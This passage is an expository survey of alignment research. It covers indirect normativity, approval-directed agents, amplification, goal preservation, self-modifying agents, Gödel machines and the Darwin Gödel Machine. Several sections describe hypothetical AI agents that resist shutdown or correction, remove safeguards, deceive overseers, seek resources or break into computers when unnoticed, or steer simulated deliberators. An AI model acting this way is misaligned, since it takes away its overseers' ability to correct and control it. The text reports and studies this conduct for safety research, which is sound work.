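Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed a decision theory for agents that other agents can predict, raised a different objection soon after Christiano's proposal appeared. He feared that the AI might get the hypothetical person to adopt a goal that is easy to maximize. The AI can't send this person a signal, but the person might simulate the AI while deciding what to value. The simulated AI would behave as the real one does, so the real AI could influence the person's decision through its own choice of behaviour.

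Suppose the virtual person is choosing between a demanding standard, under which the AI can achieve a utility of at most 0.7, and a lax standard, under which it can easily achieve 1. The person simulates the AI to see how it would respond to each. If the AI expects that a clever argument or a threat would persuade the person to choose the lax standard, it has a reason to be the kind of AI that produces one. Wei Dai thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

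Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, answered that the AI cannot influence a process that takes no account of it. He called this a reversed form of the AI box problem, because the people in the calculation must keep the AI out, rather than keep it inside a sealed computer. They should settle the standard without modelling the AI, and only afterwards score what it does. In the example, the person would choose the demanding standard without looking at the AI, which could then do no better than 0.7.

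Wei Dai replied that this separation is a sensible precaution but not a permanent one. Once the deliberators understood enough theory, they might find it useful to predict how the AI would respond to various goals before choosing one. Nesov's answer therefore depends on the deliberators' judgement about when such predictions are safe. It removes the objection that the AI can always steer the result, but it leaves a practical danger, which also exists with any other powerful agent they simulate.

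*An argument against indirect normativity*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, mentions but does not explain a further weakness that comes from combining Christiano's idea with "basilisks", the site's name for ideas that supposedly harm the people who think about them. Presumably the concern is that deliberators with vast computing power could imagine a hostile agent in enough detail for its threats to affect them. One participant agreed that this and some related issues were weaknesses of the approach.

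### One person's values after centuries of thought

Even if the definition isolates the person and nothing interferes with their thinking, their conclusions might still be bad. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that decisions about how to model the person are ethical decisions. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to suffer hunger also helps people sympathize with others. The designer also has to decide how long the deliberation lasts and what the surroundings are like. Each choice could change the result, and few people have reliable intuitions about any of them. The post also objects to making a single person a "philosopher-sovereign" over everyone else, and finds Yudkowsky's proposal, which takes in all of humanity, more acceptable.

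Long isolation is also dangerous because small risks accumulate. If each year of thought has a 1 per cent chance of leading the person irreversibly astray, the chance of getting through 500 years safely is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. With an annual risk of 0.01 per cent, it is about 95 per cent. The virtual person can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of their original state, asking fresh copies to check their conclusions and discarding any that have gone wrong. This works as long as a fresh copy can recognize the mistake, but it may fail if every copy finds the same bad argument persuasive.

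The isolation also need not last. The deliberators could gradually turn their surroundings into something like a small city and later a country, and improve their lives in whatever ways they thought would help them reason well. The person could even decide that one person should not settle the matter alone, and use the computer to bring in other people or to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal. Christiano's definition therefore requires someone wise enough to delegate the task well, even if they don't have the right values at the start. One of its first supporters accepted that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

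The blog post raises another objection based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. If the deliberation ends with a utility function that is only close to the right one, a powerful optimizer may bring about a world very different from the one people should want. One reply is that the right values may stand out so clearly that anyone who thinks for long enough will find them. The post says this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on.

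### From a defined goal to approval

At the end of 2014, Christiano proposed what he called approval-directed behaviour as an alternative to having an agent pursue a goal. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his description, in which an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

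The following invented ratings show how Arthur would differ from an agent that maximizes the utility of results.

| Situation | Action | Utility of the result | Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess game | Sacrifice the queen for a distant win | 1 | 0.3 |
| A chess game | Play safely and draw | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hugh may switch the agent off | Disable the switch | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hugh may switch the agent off | Leave the switch alone | 0.8 | 0.9 |

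The utility maximizer wins the chess game and disables the switch. Arthur leaves the switch alone but only draws the game, because Hugh does not see the point of the sacrifice. Christiano acknowledged this drawback, and himself used chess as an example of a task in which Arthur should make moves that are actually good, not just moves that Hugh thinks are good. He expected approval-directed behaviour to keep the benefits of pursuing a goal in most situations, while being easier to define and more robust to errors.

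This proposal addresses two weaknesses in the 2012 definition. Hugh is a real person who can give ratings, so Arthur can learn from examples, and no formula has to isolate a brain. A mistake in U would shape everything that a powerful AI did from then on, whereas a mistake in Arthur's estimates leads to a bad action, and Hugh can correct him as long as Arthur expects Hugh to disapprove of resistance. Hugh also cares about later events, and his ratings will reflect any that he can foresee. This answers one reader's complaint that Arthur would care only about his next action and nothing that happens 50 steps later. The more serious limitation is that Arthur's plans can't be much better than Hugh's understanding of them. Arthur may also learn the wrong lesson from Hugh's ratings, for instance that deceiving Hugh is a good way to please him.

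Christiano applied the same idea to the rule an agent uses to choose actions. A standard agent maximizes the expected utility of the world w that results from its action, E[U(w)]. It could instead maximize E[U′(a)], where U′(a) is how good the action a would seem on idealized reflection. People would then not need to give the agent a correct decision theory in advance, because reflection could settle that too. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano acknowledged that maximizing E[U(w)] might be a very useful principle for organizing a system, and that it was unclear whether maximizing E[U′(a)] could replace it.

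Christiano looked for ways to help Hugh, the overseer, get past the limits of his own understanding. He worked on a method, later called amplification, in posts on his AI control blog such as "Approval-directed bootstrapping" and "Humans consulting HCH". A person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and giving them to several copies of an AI assistant. Engineers then train a new assistant to give the answers that the person and the old assistants reached together. The person uses copies of the new assistant for still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

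In the ideal limit, which Christiano called HCH, each assistant behaves like a person who can consult other such people. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the tree has four levels below the first person, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. If each thinks for one hour, the answer draws on more than five years of full-time work. HCH keeps the hypothetical deliberation of 2012 but replaces one person's centuries of thought with many short tasks, each close to something that researchers can observe. It works only if hard questions can be divided into pieces that a person can handle in an hour, which may not be possible for questions that take years of study even to understand. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program divided the questions,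 so the experiment showed that the training could work but did not test whether people could divide questions about values.

### The definition returns in 2021

By 2021 Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan 2021). That December the centre published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report is about how to train an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check for themselves. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so that people approve of a plan that has failed. Approval alone can't deal with this case because the overseer doesn't know what happened.

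An appendix to the report restates the idea of defining utility by deliberation. People use the AI's honest answers to compare ways someone's next day might go. They choose one in which that person is safe, has time to think and is free from manipulation. The person in that imagined future chooses the following day in the same way, and so on. The person at the end of this chain judges the outcomes of the AI's plans.

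This version removes some of the strangest parts of the 2012 definition. It does not need the universal prior to isolate a brain, because the people in the chain already appear in the AI's predictions about the world. Each choice covers only a short period of fairly ordinary life, which people can judge better than centuries in an artificial environment. However, a dishonest answer at any point could pass the decision to someone the AI has manipulated. The report's definition of utility therefore depends on getting honest answers, a problem the report did not solve.

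Tamsin Leake returned more directly to the 2012 approach in 2022 and 2023 with a proposal called question-answer counterfactual intervals. A researcher receives a computer file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. One answer can supply the next question, so a chain of intervals can represent a long deliberation without anyone recording a brain. But a formula still has to locate the two files within a mathematical description of the universe. Leake's proposal picks the simplest match, so it has the same risk that this match is something other than the researcher's computer.

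## Whether an agent would change its own goal

A carefully chosen goal helps an agent's makers only if the agent keeps it once it can rewrite itself. The main reason to expect that it will is the goal-preservation argument. The agent judges every action by its current utility function, including the action of replacing that function. A successor with a different function would work towards different outcomes, so the agent expects it to score worse on the current function and therefore decides against the change.

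Suppose a chess-playing agent gets a utility of 1 for each game it wins and expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. It finds a command that would replace its utility function with one that gives 1 for every game, won or lost. After the switch, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so it would win perhaps 5 of the 100 games.

| Choice | Games won | Utility by the old function | Utility by the new function |
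|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old function | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Switch to the new function | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The old function gives a much higher score to keeping it than to switching. The new function gives 100 either way, so it provides no reason to switch. Only an agent that scores each future by the function it would have in that future would prefer to switch, because it would compare 60 for keeping the old function with 100 for adopting the new one.

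### Omohundro's basic drives

The best-known version of the argument is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which he first posted online in November 2007. The paper describes tendencies that he called "drives" because an AI will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he illustrated them with a robot built only to play chess.

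A change to the robot's software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps in every later game, but a subtle change to the goal could do lasting harm, as judged by the robot's current goal. Omohundro concluded that such a system will study itself closely before changing anything, and will make its goals explicit so that its successors serve them. He imagined an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against its original goal.

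Omohundro expected these explicit goals to take the form of a utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals can also exploit such inconsistencies. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that someone is already exploiting, but a system that examines its own design can look for all of them in advance. Consistency is not enough for Omohundro's argument, however, because it does not determine what an agent cares about or how far ahead it looks. A chess program whose utility depends only on the current game can have consistent preferences and still gain nothing by protecting its goal after the game ends.

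Omohundro used similar reasoning to predict that an agent would protect itself and seek resources. The chess robot can't win games if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that an agent can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Each copy will usually still try to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment. More computing power would also help the robot win, as would money for chess books and tutors. More resources help with almost any goal, and an agent whose goal ignores other people has no reason to avoid hurting them to get resources.

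Other reasons can outweigh these reasons for an action. Suppose that breaking into another computer would raise the robot's chance of winning from 60 to 62 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent risk that its owners notice and switch it off before the game. The attempt would reduce its chance of winning to 0.95 × 0.62, or about 59 per cent, so the robot leaves the other computer alone, though it would break in if it were good enough at avoiding notice.

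Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop a capable system from improving itself. If its designers deny it access to its own code, he argued, it will look for a way around the barrier. If they make it averse to changing its code, it can build another agent to do the work, or add a layer of software on top of the original and change only that. A rule against self-modification therefore has to cover new agents as well as changes to the old one.

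He also described three kinds of agent that would change their own utility functions. In one odd case, the agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function is zero, so it should set the function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. Carl Shulman suggested a more practical case, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge and shows it to its rivals as a deterrent. Suppose an attack reduces the agent's utility by 10, and the new desire lowers the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.1 but makes the agent retaliate if one comes, which reduces its utility by another 5. Its expected loss falls from 0.5 × 10 = 5 to 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The change therefore increases expected utility under the old function, even though that function places no value on revenge. The goal-preservation argument applies only when changing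 the function would not serve the present goal.

### An offer to become simple-minded

An agent might also give up its intelligence if doing so served its goal. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the companion to their delusion-box paper, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own code and let the environment read that code but not change it. In what they called the Simpleton Gambit, the environment promises the agent something valuable if the agent turns itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. The environment can check whether the agent has complied by reading its code.

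A reward-seeking agent has good reason to make itself a simpleton if the environment offers it the maximum reward of 1 at every step in return. If it now earns 0.6 per step and is certain of receiving the reward, it gains 0.4 per step. It loses nothing by becoming stupid, because its utility function counts only the reward. The offer is less attractive if the environment might withhold the reward, since a simpleton could do nothing about it. If the simpleton would then get 0, the agent should accept only if the probability of receiving the reward is above 0.6.

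The definitions in Ring and Orseau suggest how other agents would respond to such an offer. A goal-seeking agent should accept if the environment will achieve its goal sooner than the agent could. A prediction-seeking agent should accept an easily predictable world if its prediction rule survives the change, but not if the simpleton has to make the predictions. A knowledge-seeking agent learns by choosing informative actions, which a simpleton cannot do, so it should accept only if the environment would reveal more than the agent could have discovered. A survival agent should refuse every offer, since accepting would change its code.

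Every agent that accepts is still pursuing its goal. It compares its options by its present utility function and finds that something else will serve that function better than its own intelligence would. But the successor cannot respond if circumstances change. Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if it can change its code so that it no longer optimizes its utility function.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

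Hibbard's agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* avoids the delusion box because its utility depends on a learned model of the world. But the agent might rewrite its utility function into one that makes self-delusion attractive, so Hibbard tried to prove that it would not.

In his model, a policy π is a rule that takes a history h and returns two things: an action a′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. If π′ is the same as π, the agent has left itself unchanged. Two equations define the value of a policy:

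v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

The symbols u, γ and ρ mean the same as in the equations for an ordinary agent, but π′ makes the next choice instead of π. The function u stays the same throughout, so the agent judges every possible successor by its present goal. Hibbard's agent follows a policy π* that chooses the action and next policy with the highest value.

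Hibbard states in Proposition 4 that π* never replaces itself. He assumes that the discount is constant and that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. He also assumes that π* adopts a new policy only if it is strictly better, a condition he took from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. He sees no reason for an agent to spend effort changing itself for no improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to π′ would be strictly better than keeping π*. The value of each policy is an average over the possible next observations, so π′ must do strictly better than π* after at least one of them. But after any observation, π* chooses the best available pair of action and next policy. The pair that π′ chooses is also available to π*, so π* cannot do worse than π′, which contradicts the assumption.

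The proposition shows that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. An agent that makes the best possible choice at every step has nothing to gain from a successor. An optimal agent could still switch between equally good policies, which Hibbard rules out only by assumption. The result does not apply directly to real programs, which have limited time and memory and can gain from faster code. Hibbard notes that the framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, which the agent may modify to get more computing power.

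The agent can still change its beliefs as evidence arrives without changing its goal, although the proposition can seem to rule out both. Hibbard argues that an agent cannot use its existing model to judge in advance whether a different model would predict better. It has to learn the better model from its history, which the framework already allows.

### Three ways to value the same change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three value functions, each a different way for designers to define the value of an action. The chess example at the start of this section adapts one of theirs, in which a bug in a text interface lets the agent reset its own utility function. The agent responds differently to the same offer depending on which value function it uses.

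| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy assumed to choose later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Present or future | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | 60 | 5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to change its utility function to return 1 in all circumstances, because no other plan can score higher. Afterwards the agent may not care whether anyone turns it off, or it may care only about surviving to keep receiving the inflated utility. They regard the second possibility as the worst case, since such an agent could be hard to stop.

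An ignorant agent judges a change of goal by its present goal, but wrongly assumes that it will go on pursuing it as well as before. The agent is therefore indifferent to the change and might ruin itself by accident. AIXI's value equation contains this assumption. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as separate from their environment are typically ignorant in this sense.

A realistic agent predicts that its successor would play badly, so it refuses the change. The main theorem is that if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way, and the designer does not have to penalize self-modification.

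This improves on Proposition 4 because it does not need Hibbard's rule about ties. Everitt and colleagues observe that his proposition would also hold for ignorant agents, since they have an optimal policy that leaves them unchanged. For safety, showing that every optimal policy is harmless matters more than showing that a harmless one exists.

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, that it knows which of its actions would modify it, and that nobody else changes its utility function. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and beliefs about the world don't depend on whether it has modified itself. Under these assumptions, the result holds even if the agent can make any modification at any time. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so a later policy might handle other situations badly. It also covers only changes to the utility function,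 not changes to what the agent observes. A realistic chess agent whose utility comes from the reported score could still alter the chess program to report wins.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, because the realistic value is defined as expected performance by that function. The theorem is most useful for testing a design. A designer can check whether the agent foresees the effects of a change and which utility function it uses to judge them, rather than assume that any intelligent system will protect its goal.

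### Agents that the argument does not cover

A model-free learner has no model with which to predict what a change to itself would do. It estimates the value of an action from what happened when it tried that action before. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms of this kind, change their choices as they learn. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification, because the learning rule itself stays fixed. But such a learner might take an action that damages its own ability to choose.

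Suppose pressing a switch gives an immediate reward of 1 but makes the agent choose all later actions at random. From the next step on, the best behaviour would earn 10 and random behaviour would earn 2, whether or not the agent pressed the switch. The discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it can estimate the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another. It values the next step by the best action available there, so it gives pressing the switch a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and leaving it alone a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore presses the switch, making the same mistake as the ignorant agent.

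SARSA is on-policy, so it uses the action that the agent actually takes next. After enough experience, it assigns pressing the switch a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the agent avoids the switch. But the agent learns this only by pressing the switch, which is too late if the change is permanent. A realistic agent could avoid the switch without ever trying it.

A realistic agent that learns values by overwriting its utility function will modify itself to stop learning, because it expects that acting on later functions would serve its present one less well. Armstrong noted in 2015 that agents with most sets of values would resist further updating. The designer cannot avoid the problem by giving the agent no initial values, because it would then have no motivation to learn. The conflict is sharper if the agent has to act while it is still learning, since its current values then have many opportunities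 to influence what it learns next.

Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because it judges actions by the utility function it will have later. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not yet know where, so its current utility function shows no benefit in a proper delivery. Dewey's method resembles hedonistic evaluation, but a fixed rule for interpreting evidence determines the later function, and the agent cannot choose it by editing its memory. Because that rule is part of the agent's goal from the beginning, an agent that keeps its whole goal keeps learning, and its utility function favors changes that follow the rule. The agent may still try to influence the evidence if the rule allows it.

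A realistic agent will resist correction, and it may remove other safeguards. Designers often make agents try actions that look inferior, so that the agents do not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Such exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

### Small errors that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that an agent that comes close may not be nearly as safe as a perfect one, because a small mistake in choosing a successor can lead to a much larger loss later.

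This happens because the agent discounts future losses. Suppose it accepts any choice whose expected value is within ε of the best. If a new policy causes a loss of L at step t, the agent counts that loss at step 1 as only γ^(t−1) · L. It may therefore accept the policy if L is at most ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. An agent that cannot modify itself would choose again at step t and accept a loss of at most ε, but a modified agent may no longer apply that standard.

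Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss follows this formula, up to a constant factor, until nothing is left to lose. With utility between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount of 0.9, the most an agent can obtain from any point onwards is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If ε is 0.01, the formula gives:

| Step | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 67 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss of future value | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 10 |

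The possible loss grows faster for an agent that cares less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, it doubles at every step and reaches the maximum of 2 at step 9.

Other errors do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount. Such an agent can lose value, but no more than it would if it could not modify itself. If its utility at each step is wrong by at most 0.01, for instance, the worst-case loss is on the order of 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 at every stage. The error stays the same size because the agent protects its slightly wrong goal from further change, whereas an agent that chooses imperfectly may fail to protect even a correct goal.

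These are worst-case results, so an agent whose mistakes are random and mostly harmless might do much better than the formula suggests. Tětek and colleagues also assume that people never correct the agent. But their results show that near-perfect choices are not enough for a guarantee of the kind that Everitt and colleagues proved.

An agent that understood this danger might decide against improving itself. Suppose the chess agent could rewrite itself to win 90 games instead of 60, but would win only 5 if the rewrite damaged its goal. If p is the probability that the goal survives, the rewrite is worthwhile only when 90p + 5(1 − p) is greater than 60, which requires p to be above about 65 per cent. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects the expectation that AI systems will try to improve themselves. He adds that talk of an AI's goals and fears can be metaphorical, since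 his argument only requires that systems act as if they had them. In the chess example, however, a reliable way to check the rewrite in advance would raise p and remove the agent's reason to hold back.

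## The Gödel machine: rewriting code only after a proof of benefit

An agent that might damage its own goal needs a way to check a rewrite before adopting it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest check in this literature. His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine is also self-referential, because its proofs are about the program that searches for them.

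### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on a computer for a lifetime of T discrete steps, called cycles. Its initial code has two main parts, which share the computer's time. The problem solver chooses the machine's outputs. It can use any existing method, such as Hutter's AIXItl, and does not have to perform well. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the code and for proofs that they are worth making.

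In the main version, the utility at time t is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The designer can use a different formula, such as one that maximizes the worst possible outcome. The designer has to write the chosen formula down as an axiom, along with everything else the proofs will need.

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
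| Hardware | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11 |
| Environment | The inputs come from some computable probability distribution |
| Initial program | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory hold 010 at the start |
| Goal | The utility formula |

The designer also includes the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code, so a program can contain a full description of itself.

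The searcher tests short programs called proof techniques that output proofs. A proof technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier steps, or recording the contents of part of the machine's memory at a certain time, so it cannot insert a step that does not follow. Proofs can use recorded memory because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out its output. Some memory changes while the machine reads it, so the machine first checks that it can read the relevant part reliably.

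The searcher divides its time between proof techniques according to their length. As with AIXI's environments, a technique of l bits has a weight of 2^(−l). In phase i, the searcher runs each technique of at most i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. A 10-bit technique that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 20, when it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps. By then the searcher has used at most about 2 million steps in total. The search is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the technique needs the same 1,000 steps but is 50 bits long, about as much as six letters of text, the search may take 2^61 steps, which is 73 years at a billion steps per second.

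### One rewrite from proposal to execution

Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 cycles and gets a reward of 1 for each task it solves. Its first solver needs 100 cycles per task. A proof technique finds program A, which would install a solver that needs 50. This example ignores the cycles spent on the search. The rewrite proceeds as follows.

1. The proof technique copies A into a reserved part of the memory, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
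2. It builds a proof about a particular future moment, say cycle 20,000. The last line has to be a "target theorem", which states that utility will be higher if the machine switches to A at that moment than if it does not.
3. The proof technique calls a checking routine. The routine confirms that the last line has the right form and that enough time remains before cycle 20,000. If the proof took too long, the routine rejects it, and the searcher needs a new proof about a later moment.
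4. The routine changes a single bit, the *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It waits until cycle 20,000 has passed and then hands control to A.
5. A overwrites the old solver. It may also overwrite the proof searcher, the axioms or the checking routine.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

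### Why a proved switch takes later switches into account

A machine that adopts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to exclude this. According to the theorem, once the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another program. This holds for any utility function the designer can state formally, provided the axioms are consistent.

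The proof depends on what would happen if the machine did not switch. Its old code includes the searcher, which would keep searching and might make a better switch later. The utility of not switching therefore includes the effects of every later switch that the unchanged machine would make.

In the example, suppose the searcher would find program B at cycle 500,000 if it kept running. B needs only 25 cycles per task. Each switch takes 1,000 cycles to install, during which the machine solves no tasks and the search stops.

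| Choice at cycle 20,000 | Tasks solved from then on |
|---|---|
| Keep searching, then switch to B | 4,800 + 19,960 = 24,760 |
| Switch to a version of A that deletes the searcher | 19,580 |
| Switch to a version of A that keeps the searcher, then to B | 9,600 + 19,920 = 29,520 |

Both versions of A would complete more than the 9,800 tasks that the old solver would complete without any later switch. However, the version that deletes the searcher is worse than waiting for B, so its target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The version that keeps the searcher is better than waiting.

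A switch is "globally optimal" only relative to what the existing searcher would otherwise achieve in the machine's lifetime. The comparison excludes far better programs that the searcher would never reach. Consistency is also a weak condition, since it means only that the axioms do not contradict each other. The axioms must also be true for the promised gain to be real.

Readers asked Schmidhuber what would prevent a destructive change later, once the first change had replaced the proof searcher. He answered that the proof for the first change must already cover the effects of all the later changes that the first one makes possible. Such a proof is hard to produce, because Löb's theorem limits how far a system can prove that an equally strong successor reasons soundly.

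### What the proof secures

If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility. It can replace even its utility function, but only if the replacement is better as measured by the old one. A rewrite can still turn out badly, since the machine may reprogram itself to run an experiment because the expected gain is positive, and then learn that its old behaviour was best.

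The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true. If the axioms include the false claim that a robot's motor never overheats, the machine may correctly deduce that it should always run the motor at full power, and burn it out. Schmidhuber also noted that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine's theorems would be true only with some probability.

The proof also does not make the goal a good one, so it would not keep a reward-seeking machine away from a delusion box. Schmidhuber wrote that in some "uninteresting environments" the machine would do best by becoming dumb. For example, if the task is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This resembles the bargain that Orseau and Ring later offered their agents. Schmidhuber presented it as a curiosity, but it would be a serious failure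 for people relying on the machine to do useful work.

The proof requirement also applies only to changes to the machine's own code. The initial solver acts from the first cycle, and its ordinary outputs need no proof. If those outputs control a robot or a computer network, the solver could do harm or build a separate machine without calling the checking routine.

### Improvements the machine cannot prove

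Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some changes that would help it, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber conceded that one can design environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. A real machine must also skip improvements whose proofs it cannot find in time.

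Schmidhuber argued that this is no reason to prefer human designers, because if there is no proof that a change is useful, people cannot do much either. But engineers regularly adopt a change without proof because it worked in trials, and they can reverse it if it later fails. Schmidhuber had used this approach himself in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since measuring past success does not show that a change is the best available.

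Schmidhuber's reply to another objection, based on Rice's theorem, is stronger. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Schmidhuber answered that a machine with a limited lifetime faces only a limited number of events, so results about infinite domains may matter little to it. But the machine cannot test each rewrite for the rest of its lifetime, because it would have time to test only one. A proof is valuable because it lets the machine predict the result of a long trial in a short time.

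### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

From about 2011, Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on implementing the Gödel machine. Their chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation" appeared in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012). The most accessible account of their progress is *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview conducted for MIRI.

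Steunebrink divided the Gödel machine into a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that shares time between them. The Searcher can change all three. To run them, he built a programming system called Sleight, in which a program can inspect and alter its own code and variables while it runs. Sleight splits the work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, a program could be interrupted to examine itself up to about 50 million times per second. A program could easily break itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine it ran on.

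He considered this part of the problem solved, but the reasoning was unfinished. His team was still encoding a description of how the system works in a form that a program inside the system could use, and he thought Löb's theorem might cause difficulties. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are normally designed for facts that stay fixed during a proof, and here the facts include the prover's own changing state.

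Steunebrink did not expect a Gödel machine to succeed if people simply started it and waited. He thought its makers might have to spend a long time testing and correcting it, much as schools do with children. He was also working on a different design, AERA, meant to grow from a small initial program. Building a system that supported self-inspection was a real engineering achievement, but it did not show that the machine could prove a rewrite useful. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, says that no one had found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived, and those agents do not rely on proof.

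### Prediction and testing in GOLEM

Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (2014), short for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-architecture, was an early design that dropped the requirement of proof but still aimed to preserve the system's goal. Its goal evaluator, which stays fixed, scores possible futures. Another component searches for new programs to run the system. A predictor estimates what would happen if each candidate took over, and the evaluator scores that prediction. The system also tests candidates against its records of past events, and replaces the current program only with one that appears better.

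Goertzel wanted GOLEM to be "steadfast", meaning that it should either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting. He supported this with an informal argument, not a theorem. Unlike a Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change beneficial, GOLEM can act on probable improvements but must not change its evaluator.

The fixed evaluator prevents the search from replacing the goal, but it also preserves any mistake in the goal. Prediction adds another weakness, because a search for the highest predicted score favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. If 1,000 candidates would all really score 0.5, and the predictions are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the winner will probably have a predicted score near 0.6 and no real advantage. Testing on past records helps only if future conditions are similar to those in the records.

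### The Darwin Gödel Machine

By 2025, language models could write and edit code well enough for researchers to build a working system that relied on tests rather than proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps changes based on benchmark results. The agent changes the software around its language model, such as the tools for viewing and editing files and the steps it follows, but not the model itself.

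The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks and archives those that still work. Agents with mediocre scores can remain possible parents, since a change that brings little benefit at first may lead to a better one later. The agents cannot alter the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, so the machine is less self-referential than Schmidhuber's.

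Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These are large gains for a fixed language model, and they show that the approach works where results are easy to measure. The benchmarks do not test the goals of the resulting agents.

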